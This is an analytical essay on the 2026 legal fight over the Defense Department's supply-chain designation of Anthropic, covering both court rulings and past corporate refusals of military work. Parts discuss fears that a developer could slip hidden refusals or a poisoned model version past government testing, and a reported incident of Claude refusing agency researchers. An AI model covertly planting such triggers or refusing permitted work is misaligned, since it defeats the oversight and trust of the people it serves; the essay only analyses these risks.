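Between 4 December and 4 March, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. In his January email and others, Amodei based his arguments on Claude's unreliability in lethal attacks and the gaps in surveillance law. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

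Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of "all lawful use cases". The department held that the law already limits the armed forces and that a supplier should not add its own limits. It also wanted software that a commander could rely on without needing the supplier's consent.

One exchange did particular damage. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

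Both descriptions may fit the same offer. Anthropic could see an exception as a concession, since it would permit something the contract otherwise forbade. But an officer who has to call a company during an attack depends on whoever answers, and if dozens of missiles were approaching a ship, there would be no time to call. A contract could instead list the exceptions in advance, such as weapons that defend ships against missiles. Anthropic's offer to decide case by case made its limit look more like the veto its critics feared.

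On 9 January Hegseth issued his strategy requiring terms that allow any lawful use, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, Michael could hardly accept Anthropic's limits without making an exception to his department's rule, although he kept exchanging drafts.

Both sides also argued in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Hegseth said that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei and Michael each complained privately about the publicity.

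### A question about an operation

Michael also faulted Anthropic because one of its executives, whom he did not name, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a company that supplies the department with operational software. Michael wrote that the existing contract clearly permitted the use. Lin noted that the government's records did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or its morality. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

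Lin did not name the operation. Press reports in February had said that American forces used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the executive may have meant that raid. If people planned the raid and chose its targets, it breached neither of Anthropic's limits, even if it violated international law. Neither limit depends on whether a war or a raid is justified, so a developer that wanted to avoid complicity in unjust wars would need a broader limit.

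The remark also shows a difficulty for any supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its model. Anthropic could find out only by asking, yet the government made that one question part of its case that the company was dangerous, so other developers may conclude that it is safer not to ask.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

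He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act.

Lin considered these threats contradictory, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Hegseth's defenders could answer that a product can be both valuable and risky, and that either threat would have ended the department's reliance on Anthropic's consent. This answer works much less well if the department feared secret sabotage than if it feared that Anthropic would openly withhold its product, since forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software would be reckless.

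Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred every business that works with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He said the company wanted to "seize veto power" over military operations, and that troops should not be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

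The formal reasons came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth made his determinations the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designations that day but did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March, ten days after it sued the department, according to its appeals court brief, Anthropic (2026).

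### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the department exclude suppliers from its national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to take its case directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

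| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| Judges | Lin | Katsas and Rao; Henderson dissented |
| The risk | An adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | A person may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
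| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No; Henderson thought it was |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's speech | Anthropic's speech did not cause the designation |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply first | Urgency excused the lack of earlier notice |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

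Michael had reasoned that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law, and that this made it a supply-chain risk under § 3252. Lin held that Congress wrote that statute to deal with hidden attacks such as malicious code, and that a company openly insisting on a contract term is not committing sabotage. She accepted that courts owe the government great deference on national security, but found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would act covertly.

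The department also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he only asserted that none were available. The department could have used its ordinary purchasing powers, with Anthropic's help, to stop buying Claude. The department's regulations also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

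The government changed its account of the danger during the case. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updated models. Government lawyers later told the court that the department feared Anthropic might supply a poisoned new version, and that access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern". Meanwhile, White House officials had discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Lin concluded that the government's stated reasons were a pretext.

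Lin's finding on free speech is harder to assess. The government argued that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin replied that the limits had been in place for two years without alarming anyone, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. The timing alone proves little, because the deadline for accepting the contract terms was the same day as the punishment. The officials' statements are better evidence of motive. Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons for calling it a risk.

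Lin also relied on a concession by the government, whose lawyers said that Anthropic might secretly change a future model to reflect its own moral judgements, whatever the contract allowed. If so, accepting the department's terms on 27 February would not have removed the danger. The department could answer that a company willing to sign is easier to trust than one that refuses, but that treats the refusal as evidence of Anthropic's character, and the department had praised Anthropic while the same limits were in force.

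Anthropic did not win on every point, as Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. She also left the department free to choose another vendor and to end its contracts lawfully. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on companies doing any business with Anthropic.

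Thayer objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason to choose a different supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but it does not justify barring an aircraft parts maker from using Claude in its accounts department.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the department

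On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it decided the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the department obtained AI during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

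According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the 19 May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson criticised Hegseth's decision. But unpredictability is a reason for caution about every large language model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models, so unpredictability is not enough to justify excluding only Anthropic.

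On 25 September the court ruled for the department by two to one. Katsas's opinion, which Rao joined, relied on Anthropic's own statements about training restrictions into Claude. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic would alter the model's design to prevent uses the department considered necessary and contractually permitted. The judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the statute depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". These quotations come from an Associated Press report on myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also reports the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

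The majority cited two incidents as evidence, according to Steptoe. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The first seems to be the problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin had dismissed. If the second is the operation the executive questioned, Lin saw a question that Anthropic did not follow up, while the majority saw a sign that the company might obstruct the armed forces.

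#### Does "manipulate" require malice?

Anthropic argued that "manipulate" in § 4713 must mean something hostile because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". The majority read the word more literally. On its reading, a supplier that can change how a product behaves may be a risk even if it acts openly and in good faith.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks how far this reasoning goes. A logistics company might refuse to send its staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider might threaten to cut off a customer that does not pay. If the power to withhold or change a service is enough, the department could label either company a supply-chain risk. The majority could reply that the department must still show its fear is reasonable in each case, but that would be easy to show against any supplier that has announced what it will not do.

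Henderson thought that § 4713 required malicious intent, just as § 3252 does. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On her reading, other developers would be protected from exclusion under this statute if they stated their limits openly, whereas on the majority's reading they would not be, and their announcements might become evidence against them.

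#### Speech and urgency

The appeals court agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech, but found that the department had excluded it for refusing a contract term. This can be partly reconciled with Lin's ruling because she was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which were more hostile and much broader than the formal determinations. But she found retaliation in the § 3252 designation too, and Hegseth made both designations on the same day in the same dispute. It is hard to see how speech could have caused one and had no connection with the other.

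The judges also disagreed about urgency. The majority accepted that the department could act before hearing from Anthropic, in part because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Anthropic could respond afterwards, though its answers did not change Hegseth's mind. Lin had found no emergency, since the department already controlled when any new version of Claude would go into use. Hegseth had also told Anthropic to keep supplying its services for up to six months. If the department really expected Claude to fail in an operation, keeping it was a serious risk, though the department could argue that removing software abruptly during a war is dangerous too.

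### How both courts could describe the same model

Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its limits or directly see how the department used Claude. Katsas relied on Anthropic's ability to train restrictions into Claude. Both descriptions are accurate, because Lin was concerned mainly with a model already in use and Katsas with what its developer can do beforehand.

Any refusals Anthropic trains into Claude remain after delivery, but the company cannot add new refusals or use the existing ones to respond to a breach of the contract. It can influence the armed forces again only by offering a new version.

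The judges did not disagree much about the technology, and the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery.

Training also cannot make Claude refuse only the uses that the contract prohibits, because requests often don't show whether a person will review the answer. Anthropic could train Claude to decline every request to rank targets, but this would block uses that the contract permits, and the department's testers would notice immediately. If Claude refused only when a user mentioned an autonomous weapon, users could avoid mentioning one. Training can therefore make Claude less useful to the armed forces without enforcing either limit.

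The judges disagree mainly about how seriously to take the risk that a harmful restriction would pass the department's tests. Lin considered it speculative, while the majority found the fear reasonable. The fear has some basis, because a refusal triggered only by a rare combination of words could easily go undetected in thousands of ordinary test prompts. But any developer could train such a refusal into a model, including a developer that had signed an any-lawful-use term.

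The department could reduce this risk without excluding anyone. It could require developers to disclose the kinds of requests they train a model to decline, and test new versions with prompts from real operations. It could also keep the previous version available until the new one had proved reliable. Unlike excluding one company, these precautions would catch accidental refusals as well as deliberate ones.

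### A strike the limits may not have covered

The war with Iran made Anthropic's lack of visibility more serious. Fox News reported that the US military confirmed it was using "advanced AI tools" and maintained that humans made the final decisions. Early in the war, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Anthropic could not tell from its own records whether Claude Gov had helped select that target.

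If an officer approved the target, even after a brief review, the strike also fell outside the scope of both limits. Anyone who supports the weapons limit mainly because it might save civilians should therefore want rules for that review too. A developer cannot enforce such rules on a closed network, but it could ask for a contract that includes them and a duty to report serious mistakes to someone with the clearance to investigate.

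### After the rulings

After the September decision, the Defense Department may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in work for the department, but other agencies may still buy it. The majority said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute, myMotherLode reported, and her ruling against the government-wide ban and the wider boycott remained in effect. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, therefore overstated the decision when he wrote that it "completely validates the Department's position".

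Contractors have had trouble working out what the department forbids. In October Steptoe noted that the department had still not posted a formal exclusion order in the federal contracting system, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The department had also suggested that some companies could not use Claude on certain systems even for work unrelated to a government contract. Such a restriction may exceed its powers under the 2018 act.

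Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government filed its opposition on 18 November. Such requests usually fail, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because the issues are new and important, one judge dissented, and the decision conflicts with Lin's. The government has also appealed against an injunction that Lin issued in March. Both sides had asked the Ninth Circuit to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so a second appeals court may yet consider the dispute.

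### What the courts left undecided

The courts decided only how the government may treat a company that refuses to allow its model to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Neither decided whether Claude is reliable enough for such a weapon or whether such surveillance should be legal. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable and did not dispute them on technical grounds, and Lin's account mentions no test of Claude in a fully autonomous weapon. The dispute therefore adds little to the argument from knowledge, but it does show that an administration can reject a developer's warning without first showing that the warning is wrong.

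The rulings are more informative about who may set limits. Neither ruling requires Anthropic to supply Claude for the two uses or prevents the department from buying from someone else. The courts disagreed about whether the department could also formally label Anthropic a security risk.

Outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit case overwhelmingly supported Anthropic. They came from former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket lists only one outside brief for the government, from Thayer. The count is weak evidence of who was right, because many of these groups were defending free speech or contractors' rights and may not share Anthropic's views on weapons. But it suggests that the designation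 alarmed people who had no stake in Anthropic's success.

### One company and one administration

It is unclear from this case how another government would have responded to the same refusal. Trump and Hegseth treated a contract dispute as a political one, calling Anthropic "radical left" and accusing it of betrayal. A different administration might have insisted on any-lawful-use terms just as firmly but simply bought another model. The war with Iran was another unusual circumstance, and it clearly influenced the appeals court. Judges might defer less to a defence secretary in peacetime.

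The dispute also leaves open whether a quieter refusal would have been safer, because it includes no company that refused the same terms in private. Anthropic argued its case in an essay, an interview and a public statement while negotiations continued. Lin thought this publicity provoked the punishment, while the appeals court attributed the punishment to the refusal itself.

It is also unclear whether the limits prevented anything. Lin's account describes no planned use of Claude that either limit blocked. The department may never have intended such a use, or it may have relied on other software. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so it could not confirm that officials had kept to the terms while they were in force.

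Finally, Anthropic was large enough to bear the cost. It told Lin that if the government's actions took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers raised concerns with it about the designation. The government argued that the company's growth in the spring showed it had suffered little, but Lin replied that her injunction was already protecting it by then. A smaller developer that depended on defence work might have had to accept the department's terms before a judge could hear its case.

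## Other cases: what changed when companies refused military uses

Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, but it is unclear whether its refusal kept the Department of Defense from using AI for anything. Older cases are easier to judge because more is known about who took over the work and how long each company kept its limit.

### Google and Project Maven

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with machine learning. Google wrote software that labelled objects in the footage as cars, buildings or people, under a contract reportedly worth only about $9 million. In spring 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or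 launch weapons. The employees answered that once Google delivered the software, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks.

Google did not cancel the contract. Trope points out in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that defence contracts normally oblige a supplier to keep working during a dispute, and that quitting would have hurt Google's chances of winning later contracts. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not seek to renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

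After Google left Maven, other companies, above all Palantir, took over the work. In 2019 the head of the Pentagon office that recruits technology companies said 60 firms had applied for its latest AI project. By May 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract to $1.3 billion. The Washington Post reported that Maven used Claude to suggest and prioritise targets in the war with Iran, and court filings in June 2026 showed that it had also used Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI. Google's departure may have slowed Maven for a while, but it did not stop it. Google later won other government work, including software to detect corrosion on Navy ships and part of a large CIA cloud contract.

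Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, after six years and eight months. Two of its executives wrote at the time that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. No government had forced the change; Google had itself adopted the reasoning that states are assumed to follow in the argument about adversaries.

### Broad bans at OpenAI and Meta

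OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or hurt people. It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with the Pentagon's research agency. By the end of the year it was working with Anduril on defences against drones.

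OpenAI's ban on military use had a gap even while it was in force. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models under its own terms, and The Intercept reported that it had pitched OpenAI's image generator to the Defense Department in October 2023. The ban covered harmless work as well as targeting, and that breadth probably made it easier to abandon.

Meta had even less control because it published the weights of its Llama models and relied on a licence alone to prevent military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions connected to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta called the use unauthorised and the model outdated. Three days after the report, it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Until then the licence had mainly restrained those willing to obey it, such as American contractors, and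 had not stopped the Chinese researchers.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Seven weeks later, after a review by outside lawyers, the company disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report.

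Microsoft could enforce its terms because the services ran in its own data centres, but it did not discover the breach itself. It does not read customers' content, and an earlier review had found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza. The later review relied on business records, such as how much storage the unit bought. A developer whose model runs on a closed network has no such records, and journalists are much less likely to learn what happens there.

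According to the *Guardian*, the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first report and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. If so, the unit lost a supplier, and its surveillance may have been delayed. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

| Company | What it refused | Means | Who stepped in | How long the limit lasted |
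|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Further work on Maven | Let the contract expire | Palantir and others | Signed a classified deal in April 2026 |
| Google | AI for weapons and some surveillance | Published principles | Many defence suppliers | June 2018 to February 2025 |
| OpenAI | All military use | Usage policy | Microsoft offered OpenAI's own models | Until January 2024 |
| Meta | All military use | Licence | Nobody needed to, since the weights were public | For US defence, until November 2024 |
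| Microsoft | Some services to one unit | Switched them off | Reportedly Amazon | Since September 2025 |

### The Pentagon agreements of 2026

When Anthropic refused to drop its two limits in February 2026, Claude was the only model from its main AI partners that the department was using on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). This briefly gave Anthropic more influence than any of the companies above had. xAI agreed that month to put Grok on classified systems, and OpenAI reached its agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline expired.

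#### OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's limits

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. The two companies' own texts support this claim on enforcement but not on the wording about weapons.

| | What Anthropic asked for | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons while models are unreliable and safeguards are missing | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
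| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where the law allows it | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Other automated decisions | No further limit | No high-stakes decisions that existing rules reserve for a person |
| Enforcement | Contract | Contract, cloud-only deployment, OpenAI's own filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

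The surveillance clause changed within days. The version OpenAI published on 28 February barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as existing law defines it, and did not mention purchased data. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. Amodei had given tracking with purchased data as his example of a gap in the law. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

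The amendment is stricter than Anthropic's limit in one respect, because it omits the word "mass" and so covers the deliberate tracking of one person. It is weaker in that "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for information about Americans that the department picks up while watching foreigners, and the reference to applicable laws gives government lawyers room to argue that a particular use is allowed. Still, the department gave a competitor much of what Anthropic wanted on surveillance within days of blacklisting Anthropic, so it is hard to explain the blacklisting by surveillance alone.

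In July, OpenAI published principles stating that its contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The published contract clause is narrower, and OpenAI relies on cloud-only deployment to prevent the uses that the clause doesn't rule out. If the department changed its policy and found a way to direct a weapon from the cloud, OpenAI would have to choose between its principles and a contract that no longer clearly supported them.

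The department also seems to have wanted fewer trained refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the language and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even if the document was only a draft, it shows that the department asked for a model that rarely refuses.

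#### Google and the other suppliers

Google agreed in late April to let the department use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that the contract says the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Read literally, this might permit even mass surveillance if someone oversees it. The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI claims full discretion over its own. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Hundreds of Google employees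 had urged Pichai that week to reject classified work, but this time the company went ahead.

On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists preventing dependence on one vendor as an aim. Under Secretary Emil Michael said it had been "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Anthropic's refusal therefore changed how the department buys AI, and the next company to refuse will have less influence than Anthropic had.

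Most of the terms remain secret. A source told the Los Angeles Times that Nvidia's agreement requires use consistent with civil liberties and constitutional rights. One unnamed company's agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). Depending on the exact wording, that could be stricter than Anthropic's limit, which does not cover semi-autonomous weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) reports that Michael also said guardrails were "negotiable" with all the companies, which is hard to reconcile with the department's position that suppliers should add no limits.

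In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Defense Secretary Hegseth whether he had offered any of the eight companies narrower terms than Anthropic could get. She also cited a report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its limits. If the report is right, officials were using the deals to pressure Anthropic as well as to replace it as a supplier.

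### The arithmetic of substitution

Suppose a defence ministry wants a model for a particular use and eight suppliers could each provide it. If each refuses with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that all of them refuse is

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

The ministry gets its model 83% of the time, even though each supplier will probably refuse. For there to be an even chance that nobody supplies the model, each company would have to refuse about 92% of the time. A single developer's refusal changes the outcome only if the other seven also refuse, which happens 21% of the time. Put in numbers, the "no difference" argument still leaves a developer with a modest chance of making a difference.

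The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Situation | Chance that nobody supplies |
|---|---|
| Eight suppliers decide independently | 17% |
| Eight suppliers, with a 50% chance that they all decide together | 48% |
| Eight suppliers always decide together | 80% |
| Only two suppliers are good enough, and they decide independently | 64% |
| Eight suppliers decide independently, but pressure cuts each one's chance of refusing to 0.5 | 0.4% |

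Coordination helps because the ministry no longer has eight separate chances to find a willing seller. Companies might coordinate through a shared professional norm, though an explicit agreement could violate competition law. A large gap in quality has a similar effect because it rules out the weaker suppliers. By contrast, the department's demand for any-lawful-use terms in every contract makes refusal more expensive for all the companies at once.

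The eight companies that signed in May 2026 supply different things. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are there largely for the cloud services on which models run, and Reflection had not publicly released a model by July, according to Warren. If each of the remaining four independently had a 0.8 probability of refusing, the chance that all would refuse is 41%. But the 0.8 is invented, and the companies' willingness to sign suggests that the true probability is much lower for most uses.

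#### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied a closely related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several people all want the best outcome, and any one of them can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing dangerous research. Each estimates the step's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive, so the person who overestimates the value most decides for the whole group.

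Suppose an action's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. In a group of eight people deciding independently, at least one would go ahead 75% of the time. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that each person give weight to the others' views, for example by following a majority. If the eight acted only when at least five were in favour, they would wrongly go ahead about 0.4% of the time.

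If most of a developer's competitors refuse a use, the developer therefore has a reason to doubt its own favourable judgement of that use. However, this argument assumes that the companies share a goal and differ only in their estimates. A supplier that sells because it wants the revenue, or because it gives more weight to national defence, has not made a mistake that its competitors' opinions would correct.

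The unilateralist's curse is reversed when one company controls something nobody else can supply. The most cautious judgement then prevails, and one executive's mistaken fear can block a beneficial use. Critics of Starlink's refusal near Crimea had this worry. The lack of other suppliers makes a refusal more effective, but it also makes a mistaken refusal more harmful.

### How much time a refusal buys

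Even if every developer that keeps its weights private refused, the ministry could wait for a model with published weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that such open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The delay from a complete refusal is then roughly

delay = max(0, 4 − a) + x

where a is the number of months since closed models first became good enough for the use, and x is any extra time needed to adapt the open model. If closed models became good enough last month and adaptation takes two extra months, the refusal buys five months. If they have been good enough for a year, it buys only the two months of adaptation.

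The four-month gap is an average for general ability, and the gap on a particular military task could be larger or smaller. The department would hesitate to use Chinese models, which are prominent among open models. Michael has made American open models a priority, and both Nvidia and Reflection are developing them. So the delay may be longer than four months now and shrink as American open models improve.

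Replacing a model that is already installed takes longer. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the move was nearly complete, about seven months after President Trump's order. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the department's unclassified platform only at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). But the department kept using Claude during the transition, so it did not go seven months without AI.

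In November Michael told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted news report. He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in Amodei's statement, which lists operational planning among Claude's existing military uses.

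A few months can matter during a war or when Congress is about to vote, but they do little for a developer that hopes to hold out for a treaty.

### Drug makers and executions

Of these refusals, the drug industry's refusal to supply executions did the most to obstruct a government. In January 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped producing it after Italy, where it planned to make the drug, objected to its use in executions. Many states switched to another sedative, pentobarbital. That July Lundbeck, the Danish company that made pentobarbital, had its distributor stop supplying prisons that carried out executions. The European Union then restricted exports of such drugs, and by the time Pfizer tightened its controls in 2016, every major manufacturer had adopted similar ones.

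Some states bought execution drugs from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and passed laws to keep the suppliers' names secret. Others tried to import drugs illegally, and federal officials seized some of the shipments. Several turned to midazolam, a weaker sedative. In 2014 an Arizona prisoner took nearly two hours to die after officials used it. States also revived or adopted other methods, including the firing squad, and in 2024 Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas.

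The refusals delayed executions. South Carolina executed nobody between 2011 and 2024, largely because it could not get the drugs, and resumed after passing a secrecy law. Across the country, executions fell from 43 in 2011 to 11 in 2021, though court cases, declining support for the death penalty and the pandemic also contributed. They rose again to more than 40 in 2025. Some prisoners lived years longer because of the delays, but others suffered worse deaths when states used substitutes. The secrecy laws also left the public knowing less about how states were killing people.

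The comparison with AI is only partial. Execution drugs expire and prisons use them up, so states must keep buying more from their suppliers, whereas an AI model keeps working after its developer delivers it to a closed network. Few factories made the drugs, and European law reinforced the companies' decisions. Refusing also lost the companies little revenue, because prisons bought tiny amounts compared with hospitals, and the association with executions was bad for business. Defence contracts are worth far more, and a state prison cannot threaten a drug company as the Pentagon threatened Anthropic.

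### When a refusal changes the outcome

The drug makers succeeded for as long as they did because their drugs had few substitutes, the customer kept needing new supplies, and most of the industry refused. AI developers have rarely had even two of these advantages. Anthropic came closest in early 2026, when it was the main supplier on classified networks, but it refused alone and the department already had its model.

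In the other cases, the refusal mostly moved the contract to another company. A refusal can still matter then, because the new supplier may be slower or less capable and the dispute may make the use public. It may also improve the terms that other companies obtain. OpenAI's amendment on purchased data followed Anthropic's stand and a public backlash, and OpenAI probably would not have secured it so quickly without them. For a developer that only wants to avoid complicity, refusing is enough even if another company takes the contract.

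But these cases are a poor sample of refusals. They are famous because employees protested, journalists investigated or a government retaliated, which tends to happen when the customer wants the product badly and can find another supplier. A refusal that worked quietly would leave much less evidence. An official who knows that a developer forbids some use may never ask for it, and a ministry may drop a minor project when its preferred supplier declines.

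In February 2026, two months before it signed its classified agreement, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The withdrawal attracted far less attention than Maven. Google was apparently willing to supply a general model for any lawful purpose but not to help build that weapon. The argument from complicity supports this distinction.

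The best-known cases may also make refusal look safer than it is. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of almost $2 trillion, and Google could easily forgo $9 million. A small company that lost its main customer by refusing might have closed without many people outside the industry hearing of it. Warren asked Hegseth which other AI companies had negotiated with the department and failed to reach an agreement. A full answer would be better evidence of what refusals achieve than another study of Maven.
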